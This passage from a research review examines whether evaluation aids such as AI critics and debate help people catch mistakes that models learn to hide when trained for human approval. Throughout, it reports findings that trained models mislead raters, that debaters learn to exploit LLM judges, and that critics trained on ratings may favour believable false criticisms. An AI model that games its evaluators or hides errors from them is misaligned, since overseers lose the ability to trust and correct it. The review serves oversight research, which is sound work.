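True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Customers of the first assistant would therefore have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet they rated it as highly as the other one, and their ratings had no detectable relation to how well the purchase turned out. Their average rating fell by more than a point once they learned the outcome, so they had overrated the assistant because they lacked information.

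The human study did not include the initial model, so it does not measure how much worse people's ratings became through training. The purchases were also imaginary, and a question about one feature has a clearer outcome than most questions do. For code, hindsight would come from a full test suite or a crash in use. Someone who asks for career advice may wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the advice caused it.

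### Ordinary mistakes and optimized ones

An aid that helps evaluators catch ordinary mistakes may not help with the mistakes that remain after a model is trained for approval, because that training favours mistakes evaluators overlook. The studies differ in how thoroughly they tested this.

| Study | What people judged | Had anyone optimized it for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Questions, with help from a chatbot trained with RLHF | Only as part of the chatbot's general training |
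| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT code with bugs that people had planted or already caught | Not the planted bugs, which contractors chose to evade the critic |
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments that a model had picked as the most persuasive of 16 | Yes |
| Jain and colleagues | A realistic sample of Gemini's sentences | Not for the study |
| Recchia and colleagues | GPT-4's answers | Not for the study |
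| Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues | Arguments that models wrote on request | Not for the study |
| Shi and colleagues | Items from eight existing datasets | Not for the study |
| Liang and colleagues (*RLHS*) | Advice from a model trained on simulated approval | Yes |

Bugs that people had already caught are an especially easy test, because the mistakes that matter here are those that people miss. The "flawless" answers are a closer test of those mistakes, because a rater had already approved each one. They suggest that a critic can catch some of what people overlook. Shi and colleagues' data also suggest this, since people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). That independence is useful, but the aids in their study reduced it.

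Khan and colleagues also varied the amount of optimization, though only with LLM judges. They used best-of-n selection, with a model that had not read the story choosing the most persuasive arguments. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the models arguing for the truth gained more from the selection. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate. A lone adviser selected for approval resembles the setup in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so this is the best evidence, though not from human judges, that the structure of the help matters under optimization.

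Training applies more optimization pressure than choosing among 16 arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking with debate training than with ordinary training on AI feedback. In this method, one model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, the first replies, and an LLM judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Both studies used LLM judges. None of the experiments above had people judge the same model before and after preference training, with and without an aid, so how much an aid would reduce the rise in human error remains unmeasured.

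### When the aid is trained on approval

CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF on contractors' ratings of its critiques, so the covariance argument applies to it too. Training may favour the false criticisms that raters find most believable, and an evaluator who relies on the critic may then reject good work. A critic could also learn to raise only the problems that raters easily recognize.

Planted bugs partly protect against this, because a rater who knows where the bug is can see whether a critique found it without having to trust the critique. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code, raters agreed with one another less and the critics were much worse. Even with planted bugs, raters have to judge for themselves whether a critic's other complaints are true. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce consistent biases into the labels, which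 could make the final model worse. They did not train a model on critique-assisted ratings to find out, because of the cost.

Human supervision of the aid is a weak safeguard. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an LLM judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the judge was wrong and 17% where it was right.

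Training an aid on something other than ratings is safer. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on known answers. Kim and Lee's translator also depends on known answers, but nobody has tested it with people. Debate gives each model an opponent with a reason to expose its false claims, though the judge can still be fooled. Open-ended work has no answer key, but people can create a partial one by planting errors in good outputs, because they know which errors they added. These errors may differ from the ones a model learns to make, however, so a critic that scores well on them could still miss the mistakes that remain after training for approval.
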